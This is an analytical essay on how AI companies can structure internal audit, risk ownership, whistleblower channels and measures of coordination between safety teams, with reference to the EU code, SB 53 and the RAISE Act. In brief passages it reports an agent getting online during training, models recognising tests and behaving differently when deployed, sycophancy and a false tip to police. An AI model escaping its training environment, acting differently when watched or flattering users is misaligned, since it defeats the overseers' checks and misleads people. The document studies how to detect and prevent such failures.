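Extra checkers can make everyone less careful. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Meta's chatbot rules went through several departments and still permitted sensual conversations with children. The separation between the lines also weakens when second-line staff work so closely with product teams that they come to share the teams' appetite for risk. OpenAI weakened it at a higher level by putting research and safety under one vice-president, who is responsible both for building the models and for challenging the people who build them.

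Auditors also risk box-ticking, which organisational researchers call decoupling. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written risk registers and incident procedures that would have satisfied an auditor who asked only for documents. Investigators found that it had left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers used them.

Internal auditors in other industries also have a reputation for arriving too late. An audit would not have helped on September 20, when an OpenAI agent got online during training and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, but a drill in the spring might have. Auditors can ask staff without warning to stop a harmless run, time them, and report the result to the board before a real incident happens.

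Dependence on management is the hardest weakness to fix. Second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, and some studies of other industries find that auditors side with the managers they are supposed to monitor. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring and were told that the schedule came first. An auditor with direct access to the board could have taken the same warning to the directors. This works only if the executives can't punish the auditor for it, so an outsider should ask who can dismiss the chief auditor and who sets their pay.

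### Internal audit for an AI company

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) turn this general idea into practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Their design is based on professional auditing standards, and nobody has yet tested it at an AI company. They found little evidence that independent checks on AI companies covered governance as a whole. Most of the checks dealt with particular models or with information security.

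An independent audit can work at three levels. A model-level audit examines whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are sound and whether classifiers block what they should. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as logs, access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit checks who made which decisions, what information they had, and whether anyone overrode a rule. Model-level audits need scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date quickly because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but they can't show whether a safeguard works.

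Coordination between teams falls mostly under the system and governance levels. A company would also have to widen the plan there, because Gomez and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic risks. A company that copied their scope exactly would never audit how it handles wrongful refusals or bias.

**Staffing.** Auditors employed by the company know it well and can see its secrets without taking them outside, but the public may doubt their independence. Someone who has just moved from a safety team might also have to audit a control they helped to build, so there should be a waiting period. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an employee runs the audits and brings in specialists. Companies can change the mixture as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal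 audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

**Frequency.** High-risk areas are usually audited once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major frontier model appears roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of a model's safeguards could miss two or three generations. Auditing everything each quarter would exhaust the people who have to answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for the fastest-changing risks, and automated checks on things like access logs. A rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks and gives a lower level of confidence. They also recommend revising the audit plan several times a year, since it is easy to revise.

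**Access to sensitive information.** Internal auditors normally have the right to see everything, but access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is riskier because a stolen copy could do enormous damage. Auditors don't always need the weights. METR used only documents to review OpenAI's method for testing whether attackers could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, studied deceptive behaviour using limited, fixed-term access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models.

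The minimum evidence auditors need depends on the question they are answering. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends to do. Auditors need incident records, interviews and sometimes logs to find out what it actually does. If the company refuses to provide these, professional standards allow the auditors to give only "limited assurance" rather than "reasonable assurance". A board member should check which term the report uses.

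### An audit of one hand-off

Suppose a company requires its trust and safety reviewers to send any conversation that suggests work on a biological weapon to a named biologist on the catastrophic-risk team, who must record a decision within 24 hours. The figures below are invented.

The auditors first read the rule and look for flaws in its design. For example, it might not name a deputy for when the biologist is on holiday. Then they test whether people follow it. The register shows 60 referrals in the last quarter, of which 51 (85%) got a decision in time, 6 got one late and 3 have no recorded decision. Many companies would end the audit there.

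But the register contains only the cases that somebody referred. The auditors therefore take a random sample of 400 from the 8,000 biology cases that reviewers closed without a referral. A biologist from outside the audited team reads them and decides that 6 should have gone to the specialist. If the rest of the 8,000 are similar, reviewers missed about

8,000 × 6/400 = 120 cases

If all 60 referrals were justified, 180 cases should have reached the biologist, and only 51 of them got a decision in time, so the true success rate is about 28%. This estimate is based on only six cases, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 260. Even if only 45 were missed, the success rate would be just under 50%.

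The auditors then look for the cause and find that four of the six missed cases ended in a ban. The software automatically closes a case when a reviewer bans the account, but the reviewers had assumed that the biologist would still see it. More training would do little good, because an engineer has to change the software.

The auditors can also plant a few invented conversations in the queue, spread across shifts and languages, and time how long each takes to reach the biologist. Only the executive responsible for the queue needs to know beforehand. The auditors don't need to read the hazardous material for any of this, because the outside biologist can answer yes or no for each case.

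The report to the board gives the finding a risk rating, an owner and a date for the repair. Gomez and colleagues offer a sample finding about a closely related problem, in which a company's retention rule deleted conversation records before investigators could analyse them. The auditors should check for that here too, because deleted conversations can't appear in their sample. Six months later they draw a new sample of 400. They still won't know whether the biologist's decisions were good, because judging that requires a model-level audit with its own specialists.

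### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has turned much of this structure into a formal promise. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with "systemic risk" throughout their life, including development before release.

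Under Commitment 8, signatories divide responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or a similar independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run research and products.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to a chief auditor or someone equivalent, who tells the board whether the other arrangements are adequate.

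This is the three lines of defence with the board above them. Signatories also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets the company choose between employees and outside auditors.

OpenAI has signed the code, so its vice-president of research and safety could own the risk, but a different executive would have to monitor how it is managed. The chief compliance officer might fill that role. A regulator can check this by asking for four names, and then asking each person what they did about the risk last month.

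Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before release and have as little as two days to report the most serious incidents, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Online-safety law and American state laws

The code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The AI Act defines systemic risk more widely to include serious effects on public health and fundamental rights, so a responsible-AI team could argue that its work also addresses systemic risks. But the four named risks will probably get most of the attention.

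The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, covers online platforms and search engines, and deals mainly with the harms that trust and safety teams know well. A chatbot falls under its strictest rules only if it counts as one of these services and is large enough. California's Senate Bill 53 is more like the code, but much narrower.

| | EU code, Commitment 8 | Digital Services Act, strictest rules | California's Senate Bill 53 |
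|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Main harms | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Illegal content; damage to rights, elections, health and children | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
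| Structure inside the company | Four separate responsibilities | An independent compliance unit with direct access to top management | A published framework that describes internal governance |
| Independent check | Internal, plus external where appropriate | An outside audit every year | None required |

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. California's separate law for companion chatbots requires a protocol for users who mention suicide. Reports under that law go to the state's suicide prevention office, while reports of catastrophic incidents go to its emergency services office.

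### Separate laws and separate teams

A company might naturally assign a separate compliance team to each of these laws, because each has its own regulator, deadlines and definition of serious harm, and a lawyer who knows the Digital Services Act may never have read a frontier safety policy. One team would then write the platform risk assessment and another the model report. If a chatbot helped a user threaten a school and also explained how to make a toxin, the two teams could report different parts of the same conversation to different authorities.

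This is an inference, because no published study compares how companies organised these teams before and after the laws. The teams were separate long before most of the laws existed, so the laws could at most have reinforced the division. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, warns that the code's rules for compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes. That suggests the rules can change how a company is organised, but it doesn't show that they caused these teams to separate.

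OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is some evidence the other way, because it is used for both California's law and the EU code. It is only a partial counterexample, since both sets of rules deal mainly with catastrophic risk. A company subject to both the code and the Digital Services Act, such as Google, would be a better test. An auditor could choose ten serious incidents at the company and check whether the people preparing its reports under the code and the Act each knew about all ten.

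A company can reduce the danger with little effort by adding a column for each law to its incident register. One person then decides which authorities need to be notified of a case, and the company bases every report on the same facts.

### Robinson's case for layers of redundancy

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, argued in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3 that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. He said they need several layers of protection and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

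Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), so he knew OpenAI's formal procedures very well. He is not a programmer or data scientist. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) describes him as a conduit between the people who built the models and the interested public. His background makes him a stronger witness on how launches worked than on whether anyone can control a very capable model. He disclosed in the essay that he has hired a public relations firm.

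Bot Mutiny reports the most useful complaint from a safety staffer who quit OpenAI. He wrote that in three and a half years there, he never met a colleague who had experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes his summary of the problem: "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do". OpenAI can easily check whether it employs people with this experience, and can fairly easily hire some if it doesn't.

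OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He listed improvements to the security of test environments, to training and to monitoring, along with more work for outside evaluators. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which gives Pusateri's reply some support. But most of the improvements he listed fix weaknesses that the summer's incidents had exposed, and Robinson was criticising this habit of fixing things after they fail.

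The arithmetic of redundancy explains both the appeal of the idea and its main difficulty. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past four safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together only once in 10,000 attempts:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

If a single fault disables all four safeguards one time in a hundred, the chance of total failure rises to about 1 in 100, and a fifth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the 2011 tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

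AI companies may have many shared faults of this kind. Robinson points out that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. A model that recognises tests could pass all four, leaving the company with only one layer of protection instead of the four it thought it had. Auditors can look for such faults by asking, for every pair of safeguards, what could defeat both at once, such as a shared password, the same underlying model or the same tired reviewer.

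Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A reactor's physics stays the same, so engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail. A new AI model may have abilities that no one predicted, and some of its users are trying to defeat the safeguards. Aviation also became safe partly through trial and error, as investigators studied each crash and the whole industry adopted the lessons. Robinson's point still holds for accidents too large to learn from afterwards.

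William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar comparison with NASA's Apollo programme, which had enough redundancy to bring the Apollo 13 crew home. When Business Insider pointed out that Apollo had its own safety failures, Saunders agreed that no new technology is free of risk but said he wanted OpenAI to take all reasonable precautions, according to Futurism's *Safety Theater*.

Nuclear plants also have a regulator that can shut them down. Robinson wrote that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies, because he and his colleagues were too rushed to make large changes from within. Four days before the essay appeared, AI executives had met President Trump at the White House and committed to regulating themselves, with internal controls and outside analysts. Bot Mutiny describes the pledge as non-binding.

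### Protected channels for staff who disagree

Audits and regulators rely on employees who are willing to say that a safeguard isn't working. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

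Senate Bill 53's protection applies only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic-risk tester qualifies, but a moderator who thinks a chatbot is harming teenagers probably doesn't. Other laws may protect the moderator, especially if the company is breaking the law. The bill also covers only reports to state or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, so it offers little help to an employee who takes evidence to outside researchers or a newspaper. Both limits matter for the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed safety employees, who say the company punished them partly for working with outside researchers.

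Commitment 8 is broader in some ways. Under it, signatories should encourage a "healthy risk culture", which includes telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

A company can extend the same protection to all its safety staff without waiting for a law. The reporting channel should lead to internal audit or a director, since a report sent to the head of safety may reach the person it concerns. Anonymity protects people less on small teams, because if only three people knew about a failed test, their manager can guess who reported it. A written ban on retaliation and a director who reviews any dismissal within a year of a report will protect these teams better than anonymity.

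Most disagreements don't involve wrongdoing, and staff need a less dramatic way to pursue them. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a decision can object in writing. A panel of people who took no part in the decision reviews the objection, and the employee can propose one of its members. Management then has to answer. An AI company could copy this procedure for launch decisions, with a deadline of perhaps ten days when the objection concerns an upcoming release. Trust and safety and responsible-AI staff should be able to use it on the same terms as everyone else, because a warning about a biological weapon may come from a moderator.

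## Measuring whether the teams work together

If nobody uses a protected channel, the staff may have nothing to report or may not trust the channel, and the written policy doesn't show which. To find out how well the teams work together, someone inside the company has to track real findings, stage mock emergencies and ask the staff.

### Tracing past cases

The easiest test is to trace past cases. The tester picks ten from the past year at random, so that managers can't select only the successes. Five start from a change to a product, and the tester works back to the person who first noticed the problem. The other five start from a finding, which the tester follows until someone acted on it or people stopped passing it on.

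The incident register supplies the dates, but the tester also needs to talk to the people involved. Interviews might show that four of the five product changes began with a private message to a friend on another team. The results were good, but they didn't come through the official process, and the company will lose the informal channel when one of the friends leaves. When a finding led to no action, the tester can ask the last person who received it what they expected to happen next. "I thought the policy team had it" suggests that the finding had no owner, while "I asked twice for a decision" suggests that the recipient lacked authority.

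### Simulated incidents

Traced cases cover only problems that somebody noticed. Hospitals look for unnoticed problems by staging emergencies in working wards, with the usual staff and equipment and a mannequin as the patient. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) describes 74 unannounced exercises at a New York hospital, which uncovered 106 distinct threats to patients. Staff knew from monthly emails that exercises would happen, but not when, and the organisers had agreed in advance on conditions for cancelling one. The organisers reported each threat to someone who could deal with it, and told the participants what had changed.

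Finding a threat is often easier than resolving it. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* (Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues, 2025) followed up a national training programme in New Zealand. Clinicians who ran the local courses recorded the threats that the exercises exposed, then reported three months later on whether they had been resolved. Of the 278 threats with a follow-up report, 78 (28%) had been resolved. The rate was 48% for equipment problems and 12% for teamwork problems.

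The researchers also scored each threat for severity and likelihood, and found no significant link between a threat's score and whether the hospital resolved it. The hospitals never saw these scores, so they could not have used them to set priorities. In interviews, the clinicians said they could fix things in their own departments but had little influence over other departments. One asked the head of radiology about lead aprons and got no answer. Larger hospitals resolved fewer threats, probably because the people who could act were further away.

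The true rate may be lower than 28%, because the programme got follow-up reports from only 20 of 67 courses, and clinicians who had made no progress may have been less likely to reply. Some of the harder problems may also have needed more than three months. Bentley and colleagues, by contrast, report dealing with every threat they found. Their follow-up arrangements may explain part of the difference, but in both studies the people closest to the work judged whether a problem was solved.

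An AI company could run a similar exercise across its safety teams. The organisers might invent a chemical and label it as dangerous, so that nobody has to write anything hazardous, then send in a customer's complaint that the chatbot explains how to make it. The quickest fix, a stricter filter, would also block harmless chemistry questions in Portuguese, so the reviewer, the chemist and the responsible-AI researcher would need to talk before an executive could decide. The organisers would time each step and cancel the exercise if a real emergency began. Three months later, someone who had not taken part would check which faults the company had fixed.

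The results should stay out of performance reviews. In the National Academies workshop proceedings *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tara Behrend of Michigan State University describes surgical trainees who performed unnaturally because they feared an AI training system would record their mistakes. This made the training less effective.

### Asking staff whether they can speak up

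An exercise can't show how many warnings people kept to themselves. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School told the same workshop that staff stay silent because of oppressive hierarchies, or because they fear looking incompetent or negative. Many industries use surveys to measure safety climate, which *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* defines as workers' shared perceptions of how much their organisation values safety in its policies and practices.

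The American nuclear industry provides some of the best evidence on how useful such surveys are. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed 2,876 responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country. Staff rated 110 statements on a seven-point scale, and the main analysis used 60 of them, including one about feeling able to admit a mistake to a supervisor. The researchers compared each site's average rating with its record in the same year and the next, using measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and inspectors' findings.

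Sites with better scores tended to have better records. The statistically significant correlations for the overall score ranged from about −0.26 to −0.45, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. This moderate link accounted for roughly 7–21% of the variation between sites and was generally weaker a year later. The study can't show that a good climate caused the good records, since frequent breakdowns could also make staff gloomier about safety. Morrow and colleagues add that nobody has established a score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

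Their results also help with choosing questions. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with most of the performance measures. Almost everyone agrees with a statement like that, so an AI company would learn more by asking "When you last sent a finding to another team, did you hear what happened to it?" or "Have you held back a concern in the past three months?"

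Good survey scores can also be badly wrong. In *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) surveyed a Dutch air force squadron a few weeks before one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades. The answers suggested a very mature attitude to breaking rules and to balancing safety against the mission, but investigators later named both as causes of the accident. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 staff replied to the survey. In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey of the Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha with a very serious incident there in 2004, and Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues report that he found a similar mismatch.

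Researchers could make these comparisons only because an accident had happened, so the two cases don't show how often surveys mislead. They are still a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of safety. *Human Factors* (2020), from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, warns that survey scores do not reliably predict safety outcomes, particularly major accidents. A survey is more useful for deciding where to ask further questions. If trust and safety staff say they rarely hear back about their findings and catastrophic-risk staff say they usually do, someone should interview both teams.

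### Forty findings in one quarter

A company can count and time hand-offs between teams and compare the figures from quarter to quarter. An acknowledgement should come from a named person who has read the finding, and a decision from someone with recognised authority to make it. Timing should start when the sender has the finding, not when the recipient opens the message. Averages can hide the worst delays, so the company should also report how long the slowest tenth of hand-offs took.

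Suppose safety teams passed 40 findings to one another in a quarter, and every finding that received a decision was acknowledged on time.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all 40 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to another team | 40 | 100% | – |
| Acknowledged within five days | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| Decided by someone with authority | 18 | 45% | 60% |
| Led to a product change | 6 | 15% | 33% |

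Ten findings got no timely reply. The recipients may never have seen them, and naming a deputy may be enough to fix this. Another 12 got a reply but no decision from anyone with authority. Some may be waiting for a further test. If no date has been set for a decision, the recipients probably can't decide and don't know who can.

The 15% alone does not show that the company ignores its safety staff. Some findings are false alarms, and others describe harm that an existing filter already stops. A good response may also change the instructions for reviewers without changing the product. The company should follow every finding for the same period, perhaps 90 days, because a finding sent in the last week of the quarter has had no chance to change anything. Small counts also vary by chance. If the underlying rate stayed at 15%, anything from about 2 to 10 changes in a quarter would be unsurprising,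 so a rise from 6 to 9 would mean little.

To interpret the 15%, the company needs an independent review of the 12 findings that led to a decision but no product change. Two reviewers from outside the teams involved would read each finding with the evidence available at the time. They would write down their own views before seeing the decision and its reasons, and would not learn what happened afterwards.

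Suppose they accept 10 of the 12 decisions, mostly because the finding was mistaken or a cheaper safeguard was enough. Counting the six product changes as sound, 16 of the 18 decisions (89%) were reasonable, and the company's main problem is the 22 findings that never got one. Now suppose they accept only 2, because the reasons for the other 10 mention nothing but the launch date. Then only 8 of 18 decisions (44%) were reasonable, and faster hand-offs would mostly produce more bad decisions. The rate of product changes is 15% in both cases. (The reviewers should check the six changes as well, since a product team can close a finding with a cosmetic one.)

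The company should also check whether serious findings are more likely than minor ones to get a decision. If they aren't, as with the threats in the New Zealand hospitals, the severity ratings aren't affecting anyone's priorities.

### How people can game the measures

A team can raise the share of its findings that lead to product changes by sending only the easy ones. Suppose 6 of a team's 40 findings would lead to changes in a quarter, a rate of 15%. If the team holds back the 20 hardest, none of which would have led to a change that quarter, the rate doubles to 30% although no product is any safer. Someone outside the team can catch this by sampling the original test results and asking why certain findings were never sent.

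The other measures have similar weaknesses.

| Measure | How to improve the result without improving coordination | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Traced cases | Offer the successes | Choose cases at random |
| Simulated incidents | Warn the staff, or write an easy scenario | Keep the date secret and have an outsider write the scenario |
| Time to acknowledgement | Send automatic replies | Require a sentence on what the recipient will do next |
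| Time to decision | Record "no action" just before the deadline | Review a sample of the reasons |
| Staff survey | Press staff for good scores, or leave out an unhappy team | Have an outside body run it and report response rates by team |
| Product changes | Split one finding into several, each with its own small change | Group findings that have the same cause |

Rewards make these problems worse. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for having no accidents can unintentionally discourage them from reporting accidents. A manager whose bonus depends on having few unresolved findings has a similar reason to discourage new ones. It is safer to use the figures to decide what to investigate than to use them as targets.

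### What outsiders can infer

Companies have reasons to keep such results private. Ren and colleagues note that disclosing what red teams find can damage a company's reputation. Outsiders therefore must rely on less direct evidence.

A new model's safety report is most informative when it describes a specific change, such as a fault testers found, the safeguard engineers altered and the result of a second test. It also helps to compare successive reports. OpenAI promised sycophancy tests after its GPT-4o update, so readers can look for the results in later reports. Finding them would show that the lesson had reached the testers, though not how long it took. Missing results would be weaker evidence, because a company may not publish every test it runs.

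Published policies show what a company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The paper warns that a company may do more or less than its policy states, and that outsiders can't tell which without an independent audit. Scores also depend on which documents are assessed. The paper put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

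A specific promise is easier to check than a general one. A promise that a company "may consider" a pause is almost impossible to break. By contrast, according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the customary report.

Job advertisements can show whether a new safety employee will approve launches or only advise on them, and sometimes who will manage that person. But they describe what the company wanted when it wrote them. The company may never fill the post, or the work may turn out differently.

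Incident accounts often contain the best public evidence on coordination because they include dates. The dates in one account show that 81 days passed between Claude's false tip and Anthropic's call to the Philadelphia police. But these accounts cover only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. A company that searches hundreds of millions of records will probably have more incidents to disclose than one that never searches, so ranking companies by their number of published incidents would penalise the more careful ones.

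Organisation charts and headcounts are weaker evidence. A chart can show that a safety chief has access to the chief executive, but not whether a warning has ever changed the chief executive's mind. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring reached top executives, but say no additional security protocols followed. A headcount doesn't show what people spend their time on or whether anyone acts on their findings. Two companies with 200 safety staff each could reach decisions on very different shares of their findings, such as 18 of every 40 at one and 38 of every 40 at the other.

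Regulators can ask for better evidence than this. The EU code of practice, as published by *AI Act Documents*, lists examples of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and internal reports that are "acted upon appropriately". The code sets no figure for either, but signatories promise to keep track of key decisions about systemic risk so that they can show the EU's AI Office, on request, that they follow the code. The AI Office could ask a company how many findings its teams passed on last quarter and how many got a decision, then read the reasons given for a random sample of the findings that led to no change.
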